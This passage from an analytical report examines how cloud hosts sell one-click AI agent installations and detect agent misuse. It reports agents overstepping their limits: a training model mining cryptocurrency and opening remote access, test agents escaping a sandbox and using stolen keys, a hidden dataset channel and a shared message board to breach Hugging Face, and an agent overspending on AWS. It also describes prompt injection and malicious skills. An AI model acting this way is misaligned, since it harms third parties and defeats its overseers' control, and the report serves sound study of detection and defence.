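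DigitalOcean's installation also puts OpenClaw behind a proxy, but configures the proxy for the customer, encrypts the connection and generates a random token for each server. The customer must approve each new device. AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) lists similar protections and automatic configuration backups.

DigitalOcean's firewall limits how fast outsiders can connect, and another program blocks IP addresses that repeatedly fail to log in. Neither hides the control panel, which the customer opens at the server's public address. A scanner would probably count such a server as exposed even if nobody could get in without the token. In its launch post, AWS recommends never exposing the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that controls the agent, to the open internet.

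Both companies isolate the agent from the rest of the server. On DigitalOcean it runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, under an account without administrator rights. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the server should survive. DigitalOcean says the most common issue after a fresh installation is that the agent can only chat by default. The company considers this limit safe to lift because the agent still cannot change system files. This isolation protects the customer's server but does much less for other people, because an agent with network access and a command line has what it needs to attack their computers.

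Updates were a weaker point. Ubuntu, the server's operating system, installs its own security fixes automatically, but these don't cover OpenClaw, which DigitalOcean built separately from source code. Since February, customers have been able to update OpenClaw by running a script, if they know to. New servers did not always start with a recent version either. The July catalogue page listed version 2026.5.6, which would have been about eleven weeks old if version numbers still followed release dates.

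### What a safe installation cannot fix

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that a customer wants the agent to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Requiring a login for the control panel doesn't prevent this. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* points out that the attacker doesn't have to breach a network, only to leave the text where an agent will find it. If an email tells the agent to forward the user's private messages and the agent obeys, it sends them through the user's own account, over a connection that looks ordinary at the firewall. OpenClaw's memory makes this worse because an instruction in a document the agent read last week can take effect during a later task.

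Skills carry a similar risk. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish one. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, and later reports put the total at 1,184 as the investigation widened. Some included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that actually stole passwords. ClawHub now scans new uploads, but scanning is less likely to catch harmful instructions written in plain English for the agent. DigitalOcean admits that a malicious skill runs the same way on a cloud server as on a laptop. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how attackers could recruit agents like OpenClaw into botnets.

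Moving the agent to a rented server keeps it away from the photographs and saved passwords on a laptop. But once the customer connects an email account and a chat app, the server stores the credentials for both.

### Were they safer than manual installations?

A ready-made installation is probably safer for beginners than a manual one. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realised, and a ready-made installation spares beginners some of those decisions. Someone copying commands from a tutorial might forget the token or leave the proxy open, whereas DigitalOcean's engineers had to get these right only once. But an outdated program in the shared installation reached every new customer until the company replaced it.

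The scans cannot show whether one-click installations were safe, because none of the published counts separates them from manual ones. DigitalOcean accounted for 35% of Hunt.io's sample, but this does not show that its one-click installation was unsafe, since customers had been installing the program there by hand. Modat already found DigitalOcean to be the leading host on 28 January, a day before the company's earliest dated catalogue page. Censys found that most panels required a token, but manual installations could require one too, so this does not show that the one-click versions were safe.

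A fair test would follow two groups of new servers on the same host, one set up with one-click installation and one without, and count how many in each group had a missing login, an old version or a break-in after a month. DigitalOcean and its competitors could run it, since they know which servers started from their own images. Without it, the claim that one-click installations are safer rests on their design, which is plausible evidence that they start out safer but weaker evidence that they still are in the sixth month.

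### What hosts stood to gain

Hosts wanted to sell model calls as well as servers. An agent calls a model repeatedly, so this income may matter more than the monthly server fee, though the fee is more visible. In its launch announcement, DigitalOcean described the installation as a way onto its model service, which it expected agents to use heavily and continuously. AWS made its own model service, Bedrock, the default, so a Lightsail customer pays for the server and for every message the agent handles. Alibaba Cloud created a model subscription for OpenClaw users. Caixin Global (2026) names the low cost of Chinese models as one cause of the boom, and low prices may have encouraged people to leave agents running.

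Hosts also feared losing customers to rivals. Tencent's chatbot had about a third as many users as ByteDance's, and Liu and Osawa's *Tencent Bets on OpenClaw to Make Up for Lost Ground* describes eight OpenClaw-based products that Tencent introduced in one month to catch up. A developer who sets up an agent on one host may later rent databases and storage there too. Tarun Chinmai Sekar, an engineer at the cloud company Akamai, co-wrote a post urging people to move their agents from laptops that go to sleep to the cloud. A host that waited for a safer version of OpenClaw would probably have lost some of these customers, while others would have installed the program on its servers anyway.

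Much of the potential harm fell on people other than the hosts. If an attacker stole a customer's model key, the customer or the model provider would pay for the calls. If a hijacked agent sent fraudulent messages, the recipients would suffer. The main direct burden on a host is the time its staff spend on complaints. Internet providers faced the same imbalance with botnets.

### A $12 server and a $40 complaint

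These invented figures show how that cost could affect a host's choices. Suppose a $12 server leaves the host $3 a month after expenses. If an employee has to read the logs, write to the customer and check the answer, one complaint might cost $40, more than thirteen months of the server's margin. The loss may be larger if the customer is new, since DigitalOcean has offered new accounts $200 of credit for their first 60 days, enough to run the small server for free.

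The product can still be profitable. A thousand such servers earn $3,000 a month. If ten of them draw a complaint, the host spends $400 and keeps $2,600. It loses money only if more than 75 of the thousand draw a complaint each month. The host therefore has little reason to stop offering the installation, though it has a strong reason to spend less on each complaint.

Better defaults can reduce complaints. If engineers spend $20,000 improving an installation that 10,000 customers use, the work costs $2 a customer. If each complaint costs the host $40, the work pays for itself once it prevents 500 of them. The host gains nothing from preventing harm that wouldn't have led to a complaint, so it has more reason to prevent attacks that people notice and report than unnoticed thefts of the customer's own data.

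Once a complaint has arrived, automatic suspension is cheaper than investigation. Suppose suspending a $12 server costs the host $1 and investigating costs $40. Even if the customer is innocent, leaves because of the suspension and would otherwise have stayed another year, the host loses only $36 of future margin, for a total of $37. On these numbers, a host that cares only about money should never investigate a complaint about such a server.

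If the same customer also brings in $10 a month from model calls after costs, a year's margin rises to $156. Investigating then makes financial sense if suspension has more than about a one-in-four chance of driving the customer away. The host therefore treats a customer who buys the model elsewhere more harshly for the same conduct, and it might not suspend a very profitable customer even when the complaint is justified.

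In the short run, a host's cheapest option is to do nothing, especially about an exposed panel that nobody has complained about. Blacklists and legal duties to process complaints limit how far a host can ignore complaints, but give it little reason to look for servers that are merely at risk. The economics therefore favour preventing problems before the sale and suspending servers quickly after a complaint, but neglecting them in between.

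Hosts could improve that middle period with little effort. Hunt.io suggested that abuse desks notify customers with exposed installations. If its sample was representative, DigitalOcean had about 6,000 of the 17,500 panels. A host can find the panels on its own network with the same search an outsider uses. An automatic email could then name the server, explain the flaw and give the command that updates the program. Detailed notices of this kind worked in Vasek and Moore's experiment with infected websites.

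### The case for making it easy

The strongest defence of the hosts is that people were going to run OpenClaw anyway. In China, engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install it at a customer's home or office, and charged again to remove it if the customer became worried. The security firm Token Security found that employees at 22% of its client companies were using OpenClaw without the IT department's permission. A separate server with a login and an isolated environment is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have put the agent on a work laptop. A company can also forbid laptop installations more easily if it offers staff an approved alternative.

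This argument is weaker for people who would not have deployed an agent if it had stayed difficult. Suppose one-click deployment halves the risk of a serious incident per agent but triples the number of agents. Serious incidents would then rise by half. Hosts marketed to these newcomers; Tencent Cloud, for example, advertised "zero-config for beginners". Global Voices' account of people giving up on local agents suggests that difficulty deters many beginners, but nobody has measured how many of the new cloud customers would have managed to set up an agent without one-click deployment.

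Easy deployment also gives the host some control that it lacks when customers install the software by hand. The host knows which accounts used its OpenClaw image, so it can warn those customers of a flaw without scanning anything or reading their data. It can also withdraw a dangerous version from its catalogue or change a default for every new customer. DigitalOcean released security improvements this way in February.

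A host has the most control before the customer deploys the agent with one click. Afterwards, the customer has full administrator access, can turn off any protection and may never run the update script. A host could keep more control by updating the agent itself, as on a managed platform, but it would risk breaking agents that customers depend on. It would also take more of the blame, and perhaps legal liability, if an update caused harm. DigitalOcean instead tells customers that the assistant runs on their own infrastructure. This leaves maintenance to people who may have chosen the one-click version because they didn't know how to maintain an agent themselves.

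## What hosts noticed when agents misused their services: Alibaba Cloud, AWS and Modal

After a customer starts an agent, the host can follow it only through traffic, bills and complaints. Three incidents made public between December 2025 and July 2026 differ in which of these signals came first. At Alibaba Cloud, a firewall flagged the misuse as it happened. At AWS, a customer learned from a card charge that an agent had spent thousands of dollars in about a day. On Modal, a cloud platform for AI workloads, agents used an innocent customer's application as a base to attack another company, and the victim raised the alarm.

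### A firewall alert at Alibaba Cloud

ROME is an AI model that Alibaba researchers trained to work as an agent, mainly on programming tasks. During part of the training, which ran on Alibaba Cloud servers, the model attempted tasks by running commands in a sandbox and received a reward when it succeeded.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from those servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and other traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers met urgently and at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as an intruder or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

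The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs contained the commands that had caused the traffic. Without being told to in any of its tasks, the model had diverted processors from training to mining and, in another episode, opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote control of the server.

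The firewall's data on where traffic went and what it looked like was enough to show that something was wrong, but only the training team's logs showed that the model was responsible. A host watching an ordinary customer's server would have only the traffic data, and would probably have made the same initial guess as the researchers.

The team could have ended the misuse at any time by stopping the training run. The researchers give no dates, so it is unclear how long they took to end it, but the alerts continued through several runs while they looked for the cause. They later trained the model on examples in which an agent has a similar opportunity for misuse but acts safely.

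This was an easy case for a host because somebody had already set rules for what the training servers could connect to, and the people who received the alerts wanted the behaviour to stop. The customer of a $12 server may have set no such rules, and alerting a customer who is mining on purpose achieves nothing.

### The $6,531 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology that connects the internet's large networks. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. The author claimed to be "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network, and gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the request and the members' reactions in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

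The members told the agent to read the registration guide. Within two hours, they began to worry in their chat channel that "an index" meant scanning everyone's machines for open ports. One member doubted that the author was an agent and suspected a scam. The members could refuse to connect the agent, but they could not see what it was doing at AWS.

The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) that the agent concluded it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, which divide traffic among servers. This was far more power than the job required, since most DN42 members run small virtual servers. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time.

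About a day later the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30 and stopped the agent. AWS later reduced the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

If each of the five servers cost about $2 an hour, together they would have cost roughly $240 a day, so most of the bill must have come from the duplicates, the load balancers and network traffic. DN42 members may have added to it, since they misled the agent for fun and Lan Tian's post has a section titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress traffic is data sent out of AWS).

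The evidence is weaker than the exact figure suggests. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, points out that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, because outsiders cannot check the original messages. The email that reported the bill also asked for donations, which gave its author a reason to stress the loss.

#### What limits were in place

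AWS could have noticed the spending, because it knew which account had requested each server, when each one started and what it cost per hour. But the requests broke no rule, since they came with a valid key that the operator had deliberately handed over, and a person preparing for a busy sales day might order the same servers.

AWS lets customers set budget alerts, but many do not. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026), an AWS page, calls surprise bills one of the most common problems for startups and offers an agent that checks for missing alerts and other risks. This operator found out from the card charge, so either there was no alert or it came too late.

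Even a working alert might have come late. Wiggers reports that cloud engineers warn that billing data lags an agent's spending by about a day. The agent in this case spent an average of about $272 an hour, so a $100 limit would have taken effect after 22 minutes if AWS had enforced it immediately. With day-old data, the limit would have taken effect only after the agent had spent the full $6,531.

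AWS also sets quotas on how many processors an account can run at once. The first five servers alone needed 240 processors, so this account's quota must have been high. A lower quota, or a key that let the agent start only small servers, would have blocked the order before it cost anything.

A host could reduce the delay by estimating costs when a customer orders a server, since it already knows the hourly price. Network traffic is harder to estimate in advance. The host could also refuse new servers above the limit while leaving the existing ones running. This would have prevented most of the duplicates here, and it would avoid most of the harm behind the usual objection to an automatic shutdown, which is that it could take a shop offline on its busiest day.

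Torii, which sells software management tools, counts five new spending controls from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google between 18 June and 26 August 2026. Most of these cover AI models and subscriptions. The AWS control is for AgentCore, its service for running agents, so it might not restrain an agent that rents ordinary servers with a customer's key. The programmer Willison (2026) went further, titling an October post "We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything".

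Hosts have mixed incentives to build such limits. They earn money when customers overspend, but lose some of it to refunds and staff time, as AWS did here. Overspending also shows up on the customer's bill. If the agent had instead found a cheap way to scan strangers' machines, neither AWS nor the operator would have had a financial reason to notice.

### Modal: a base in somebody else's account

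In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a closed test environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service. They then looked for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

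The table combines the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident with dates from Hugging Face and the press. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public website from the test environment |
| 9 July, 08:30 | An agent runs code in a customer's container on Modal |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data to the agents |
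| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributes the attack to its models |
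| 28 July | Reuters names Modal |

The agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

#### An innocent customer on an intact platform

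The Modal customer was running an application that executed code people submitted for CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Fortune the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet. That was careless, but the customer had not started the agents and had no part in OpenAI's test. As with a stolen account, even a strict identity check would have led investigators to the wrong party.

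The intrusion was also hard to recognise. The application existed to run other people's programs, so unfamiliar code was not in itself suspicious. Many AI developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so connections to it would have looked normal too.

Bubna said "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way". The agents took full control of the customer's container but did not break out into Modal's systems or reach other customers' containers. OpenAI's report supports this, and Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had amended its account to make the same point.

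Like the container around DigitalOcean's OpenClaw agent, this isolation did little to protect outsiders. Hugging Face would have been safer if Modal or its customer had also restricted the container's outgoing connections.

#### What Modal might have seen

Modal or its customer had 44 hours to notice the misuse between when the agents first ran code in the container and the first leak from a Hugging Face server. The agents were active for much of that time. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian company noze, gives daily totals for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. About 4,900 of them (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July.

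Modal could in principle have seen from network traffic that the container was connecting to temporary relays and public text-sharing sites. On the evening of 12 July, the agents also used the container to join Hugging Face's private company network. A container for testing code would rarely need to do that, but by then the agents had been inside Hugging Face for more than a day. OpenAI's report mentions no warning from Modal.

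The best evidence was inside the container, from which Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while fighting the intrusion. Hugging Face used the logs to work out what the agents had done. Modal would normally have had no reason to open those logs.

Even if Hugging Face had complained to Modal at the first leak, giving the customer 24 hours to reply, as AWS may do, would have taken too long. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrative control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Modal would have needed to act before asking the customer. It could have cut the container's outgoing traffic with little harm to the customer, who would have lost only a test application for a while.

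#### Why disconnecting one service might not have been enough

OpenAI says the agents used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only looked at the other two. They also passed data through sites that needed no account. For some of their work inside Hugging Face, they left instructions in one of its public datasets, which the captured servers checked every five seconds. Modal could not have seen that traffic, because it ran between Hugging Face's servers and Hugging Face's website.

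Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents shared keys and methods there, so if one lost its access, others already had what it had posted.

On 12 July an agent in the Modal container downloaded a 731-megabyte private file. A few hours later, another agent obtained the same file through OpenAI's own internal service. This suggests that agents might have obtained the file even without Modal.

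However, Hugging Face describes the container as the agents' base for the entire campaign. If Modal had closed it on 9 or 10 July, the agents would have had to find another machine that could run their code and reach the internet freely. They might have managed this within hours, given how many exposed accounts they found, but nobody can tell from the records. Losing the container would probably have slowed the attack, and might have given Hugging Face time to catch the agents earlier.

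Weeks earlier, on 26 May, OpenAI's agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed keys to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's service for web applications. Nineteen minutes after starting it, they set up a second one under another user's account. A host would therefore have had to act within minutes and look for the same pattern in accounts with different owners.

#### Who noticed and who could have stopped it

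OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents because all of them ran on its machines, whatever outside services they used. It also had the earliest warning. On 27 June its monitoring detected a scan of the internal network, and staff traced it to agents taking the same cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

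Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers without help from any of the hosts involved. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used an AI model to sort through security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

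Finding out who was responsible took another week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys that OpenAI had found while investigating its own alert. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an internal OpenAI service in its evidence.

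The connection came from comparing two companies' records and would not have appeared in any host's customer file. A shared list of stolen keys and suspicious addresses might have helped sooner, since each company had part of the evidence by 19 July.

OpenAI's disclosure left open who should be held responsible for the attack. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the company's conduct looked more like recklessness. A victim would face the same difficulty in suing an operator whose agent broke in unprompted.

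### Which signals would have worked

The signal that exposed one incident would often have missed the others.

| Signal | ROME | DN42 | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken policy | Raised the alarm | Unlikely, because the operator had given full access | Possible if someone had restricted outgoing traffic |
| Spending | Weak, because the team already had the processors | Alerted the operator after about a day | No known sign |
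| Outgoing traffic | Part of the firewall alert | Possible if a large scan had begun | Visible, but partly hidden among normal requests |
| Outsiders' reports | None known | Members were suspicious within two hours | Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers |

Policy violations can give the earliest warning, because the host or customer decides in advance what a machine may do. Writing a rule that fits each machine takes work. A general-purpose server needs to connect to thousands of addresses, but a container that only tests submitted code may need hardly any. A host could block outgoing traffic from such containers by default and let customers allow the connections they need. That might have stopped OpenAI's agents from using Modal as a base, even if nobody there recognised them as AI agents.

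Spending works best as a warning sign when an agent makes an expensive mistake while acting with its operator's permission. It does little against an agent that does its damage from a cheap server, and it doesn't show whether an agent or a thief ran up the bill. Wiggers also describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to run AI models. AWS would not need to know whether an agent or a thief was responsible to limit the loss.

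The charges from a breach can also appear at a different company from the one that was breached. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a cloud host, and obtained secrets belonging to at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. That spending would have appeared mainly at the companies selling the models, while the evidence of theft was at Railway.

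Hosts can use outgoing traffic more widely than any other signal, because they already carry it and need no help from the customer. However, they usually do not know what a server is supposed to be doing, which makes misuse harder to recognize. Mining traffic stood out on ROME's servers because those servers were supposed to be training a model. Hosts could ask customers to choose from a few broad descriptions of their intended use when they sign up, then compare the traffic with the answer. This would not stop dishonest customers from lying, but the Modal customer would have had no reason to lie.

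Reports from victims are usually the most specific, but they arrive last and depend on the victim's skill. Hugging Face had trouble analysing the attack even though it has security specialists and its own computing power. The commercial AI models it tried first blocked many of its requests because the attack logs looked like a hacking attempt. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The wholesaler whose order records were deleted would probably have sent the host a few log lines and waited.

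The delays at OpenAI had a different cause. Its staff noticed the agents in June but did not stop them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an experiment if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and a host that does not also run the model could not use this method.

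A host could copy the 30-minute rule, but its mistakes would do more harm. Pausing a server by mistake may stop a paying customer's business, whereas OpenAI loses only some research time when it pauses a test by mistake. The rule would suit a block on outgoing attack traffic better than a shutdown of the whole account.

Hosts can also reduce the harm from agent misbehavior they fail to notice. After a customer's agent deleted a company's entire database on Railway, the host recovered the data and changed how deletion works, Tom's Hardware reports. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but deletions made by a program took effect at once. Now customers have 48 hours to undo either kind. This works even if Railway doesn't detect the misbehaving agent, but it protects only data stored at Railway and would not help a stranger whose computer the agent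 had attacked.

### When the host's own engineer runs the agents

In November 2026 a Railway engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a rival cloud platform. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned the company's network, but no data was lost (Waqas, 2026, *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*).

The engineer's admission confirms that the testing took place. The more serious claim, about what the agents were trying to get, comes from a competitor's founder, who has a commercial interest in the story. One engineer's conduct also isn't evidence that Railway's managers ordered or approved the testing. But the case shows that a host's own staff can operate the agents that someone else complains about.

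If Primcloud's complaint had gone to an abuse desk at Railway, its staff would have had to judge a colleague on a competitor's evidence. They might have been tempted to accept an explanation they would have rejected from a customer. A host could also treat a rival's harmless research as an attack and suspend the account.

The other incidents involved milder versions of this problem. Alibaba both sold the cloud service and trained the model that misused it, though this may have helped, because its researchers had good reason to follow up the firewall's alerts. AWS earned money from servers that the DN42 agent did not need. OpenAI had to decide whether to interrupt its own tests, and in June its staff let them continue.

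Someone outside the company would be a better judge of a complaint about a host's own staff. Upstream providers took that role with McColo, but they see too little of a single server to judge what an engineer's agents did. It would be more proportionate to require the host to preserve the server's logs as soon as the complaint arrives and give them to an independent investigator. Primcloud would then not have to rely on the engineer to admit what the agents did.

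## Agents that rent their own servers

In all of these incidents, a person or company held the account the agents acted from, even when that customer had nothing to do with the agents. During 2026, several companies released tools that let an agent open a hosting account, pay for it and deploy software. The most prominent tools still tie the agent to a person, but a few sellers advertise servers that an agent can rent with only a cryptocurrency wallet, which leaves the host with no human customer to warn or identify.

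### Opening an account on a person's behalf

On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced a system it had designed with the payment company Stripe. A person installs Stripe's command-line program, signs in and asks a coding agent to build something. The agent chooses the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which creates an account if the user's email address does not already have one. Cloudflare then returns a key that lets the agent start a subscription, register a domain name and put an application online.

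The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service and add a payment method if Stripe does not have one. A user who already has a Cloudflare account must also grant the agent access to it. The agent never receives the card number, and Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider unless the user raises the limit. A similar limit would have prevented most of the $6,531 bill in the DN42 case, although an agent using ten providers could still spend $1,000 a month.

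Cloudflare's full launch article describes agents as acting on behalf of users, which is more accurate than its summary's claim that they "can now be Cloudflare customers". A complaint about an application that an agent runs on Cloudflare would lead to a person with a Stripe account. But that person may never have visited Cloudflare's website, and might mistake a warning from its abuse desk for spam. Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. If a platform asks new users only for an email address, it can tell Cloudflare very little about who they are.

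### Paying without an account

An agent can also use the x402 protocol to pay for some services without opening an account. When the agent requests a service, the server replies with a price and the status code 402 ("Payment Required"), which gives the protocol its name. The agent's wallet signs a payment, typically in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar. The agent then repeats the request with the payment attached. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation now hosts it with around 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and AWS.

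The seller sees a wallet address, which may not reveal the owner's name. Whether a person has approved the payment depends on how the wallet works. Cloudflare has announced wallets that belong to a customer's account and let the customer set each agent's allowance, permitted sellers and maximum payment. An agent can identify itself to sellers but doesn't have to. According to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, Cloudflare compares unidentified agents to people who use VPNs and will let them through if they pass its usual bot detection.

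x402 was built into tools for buying data and software services first. Bankless, another cryptocurrency publication, treats buying the server itself without anyone's permission as a separate problem, and describes a project called Conway as an attempt to solve it.

### Conway and its automatons

Conway Research introduces *Automaton*, an open-source agent program that appeared in early 2026, with the complaint that "the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server." When someone first runs the program, it generates a wallet and uses it to obtain a key for Conway Cloud, which sells virtual servers, domain names and access to AI models for stablecoins. No human has to set up an account. The agent then has to earn enough to pay its bills. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful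 agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a copy of itself.

People are still involved at several points. A creator installs the program, writes its first instructions, supplies a wallet address and has the right to audit every change the agent makes to its own code. Conway Cloud's owner, Sigil Wen, bought physical servers for it. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen described thousands of agents using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to earn money. The models available at launch included Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's, and any of those companies could refuse to serve Conway.

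A victim of one of these agents could therefore complain to Conway, which could shut down the agent's virtual server. If Conway ignored the complaint, the victim could go to the company that connects Conway's machines to the internet, as researchers did with McColo. The agent's creator would be harder to hold responsible, because Conway may know them only by a wallet address. Conway's program has three fixed rules, and the first forbids harming people or breaking into systems, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. But these rules are instructions to a model, and the incidents at Modal and Alibaba Cloud show how far a model can stray from what its developers intended.

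EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong."

Other sellers rely on ordinary hosts even more directly. Singularity Cloud Network's *x402 Compute*, an extension for OpenClaw, lets an agent pay in stablecoins for a server hosted by DigitalOcean or Vultr. DigitalOcean would presumably list the reseller as its customer, and its abuse desk would face the same choice as with a bulletproof reseller.

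### A market with no company in the middle

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes going further, so that agents no longer need a human to hold their bank account or sign their contracts. Xu's reasoning is partly about cost. If a card processor charges at least $0.30 per payment, the fee on a $0.001 model call is at least 300 times the price of the call, while some blockchain networks charge a fraction of a cent. Xu also argues that millions of agents would make too many transactions for people to approve one by one.

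In the proposed market, owners of AI chips would list their hardware, prices and available hours on a blockchain. Agents would bid from their own wallets, and smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, would allocate the machines and release the payments. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes the attraction as computing that anyone can buy "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting". Some of this already exists. Venice.ai sells access to freely downloadable models for cryptocurrency, and Phala rents out sealed hardware that prevents even the machine's owner from reading an agent's keys.

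Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), many of them from the academic initiative IC3, are more reserved in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They think decentralised AI projects have mostly shown that their systems can work, but still need to show that they can compete with centralised ones on cost. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, and call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

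A decentralised market would still run on physical machines in buildings, and Xu's budget for a self-supporting agent includes credits bought from model providers. A court could order several parties to act, though each could stop only part of the agent's activity.

| Who receives the order | What they could stop | What might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | The copy running on it | Copies on other machines |
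| Company behind the market's website | New rentals through the website | Rentals arranged directly on the blockchain |
| Model provider | Calls from the agent's account | Programs already running, or a switch to another model |
| Stablecoin issuer | Spending from a frozen wallet | Payments in other currencies |
| Creator | Whatever the creator still has keys for | An agent that holds its own keys |

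The machine's owner might be an individual who rents out a few chips at home, has no staff to handle abuse reports, and doesn't know what the chips are running. Sealed hardware would stop that person from inspecting the agent, but not from unplugging it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents that keep trading after their owners die, with "no operator to subpoena". They expect control to move to the companies the agents deal with, such as stablecoin issuers that freeze funds and websites that delist an agent.

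An agent whose makers call it unstoppable can still have an operator who could stop it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain whose rules nobody has been able to change since 2 August 2026. It still halts if its wallet runs out. Its operator can also stop it by turning off a program on an ordinary computer or by withholding a key that must sign the data for each step, so a judge who wanted the agent stopped would only need to find the operator.

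For compensation, Xu considers making a human sponsor liable, requiring insurance, or having the agent deposit cryptocurrency that victims could claim. Xu recommends starting with sponsors and shifting gradually to the other two. An agent that earns a few dollars a day could not deposit enough to cover the wholesaler's $50,000 loss. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that treating such an agent as a legal person could shield the people behind it. They would let courts freeze the agent's funds while keeping those who enable or profit from the agent liable. A host that knowingly rented to anonymous agents might fall into that group.

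AWS and Hetzner give a customer time to reply to an abuse report because the customer may be innocent or may know what went wrong. A host has less reason to wait when the customer is an agent rather than a person. The agent could reply within seconds, but its explanation might be fluent and false. Nobody would lose a business if the host cut the server off by mistake, unless the agent was doing work for somebody.

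### How well agents obtain and keep servers

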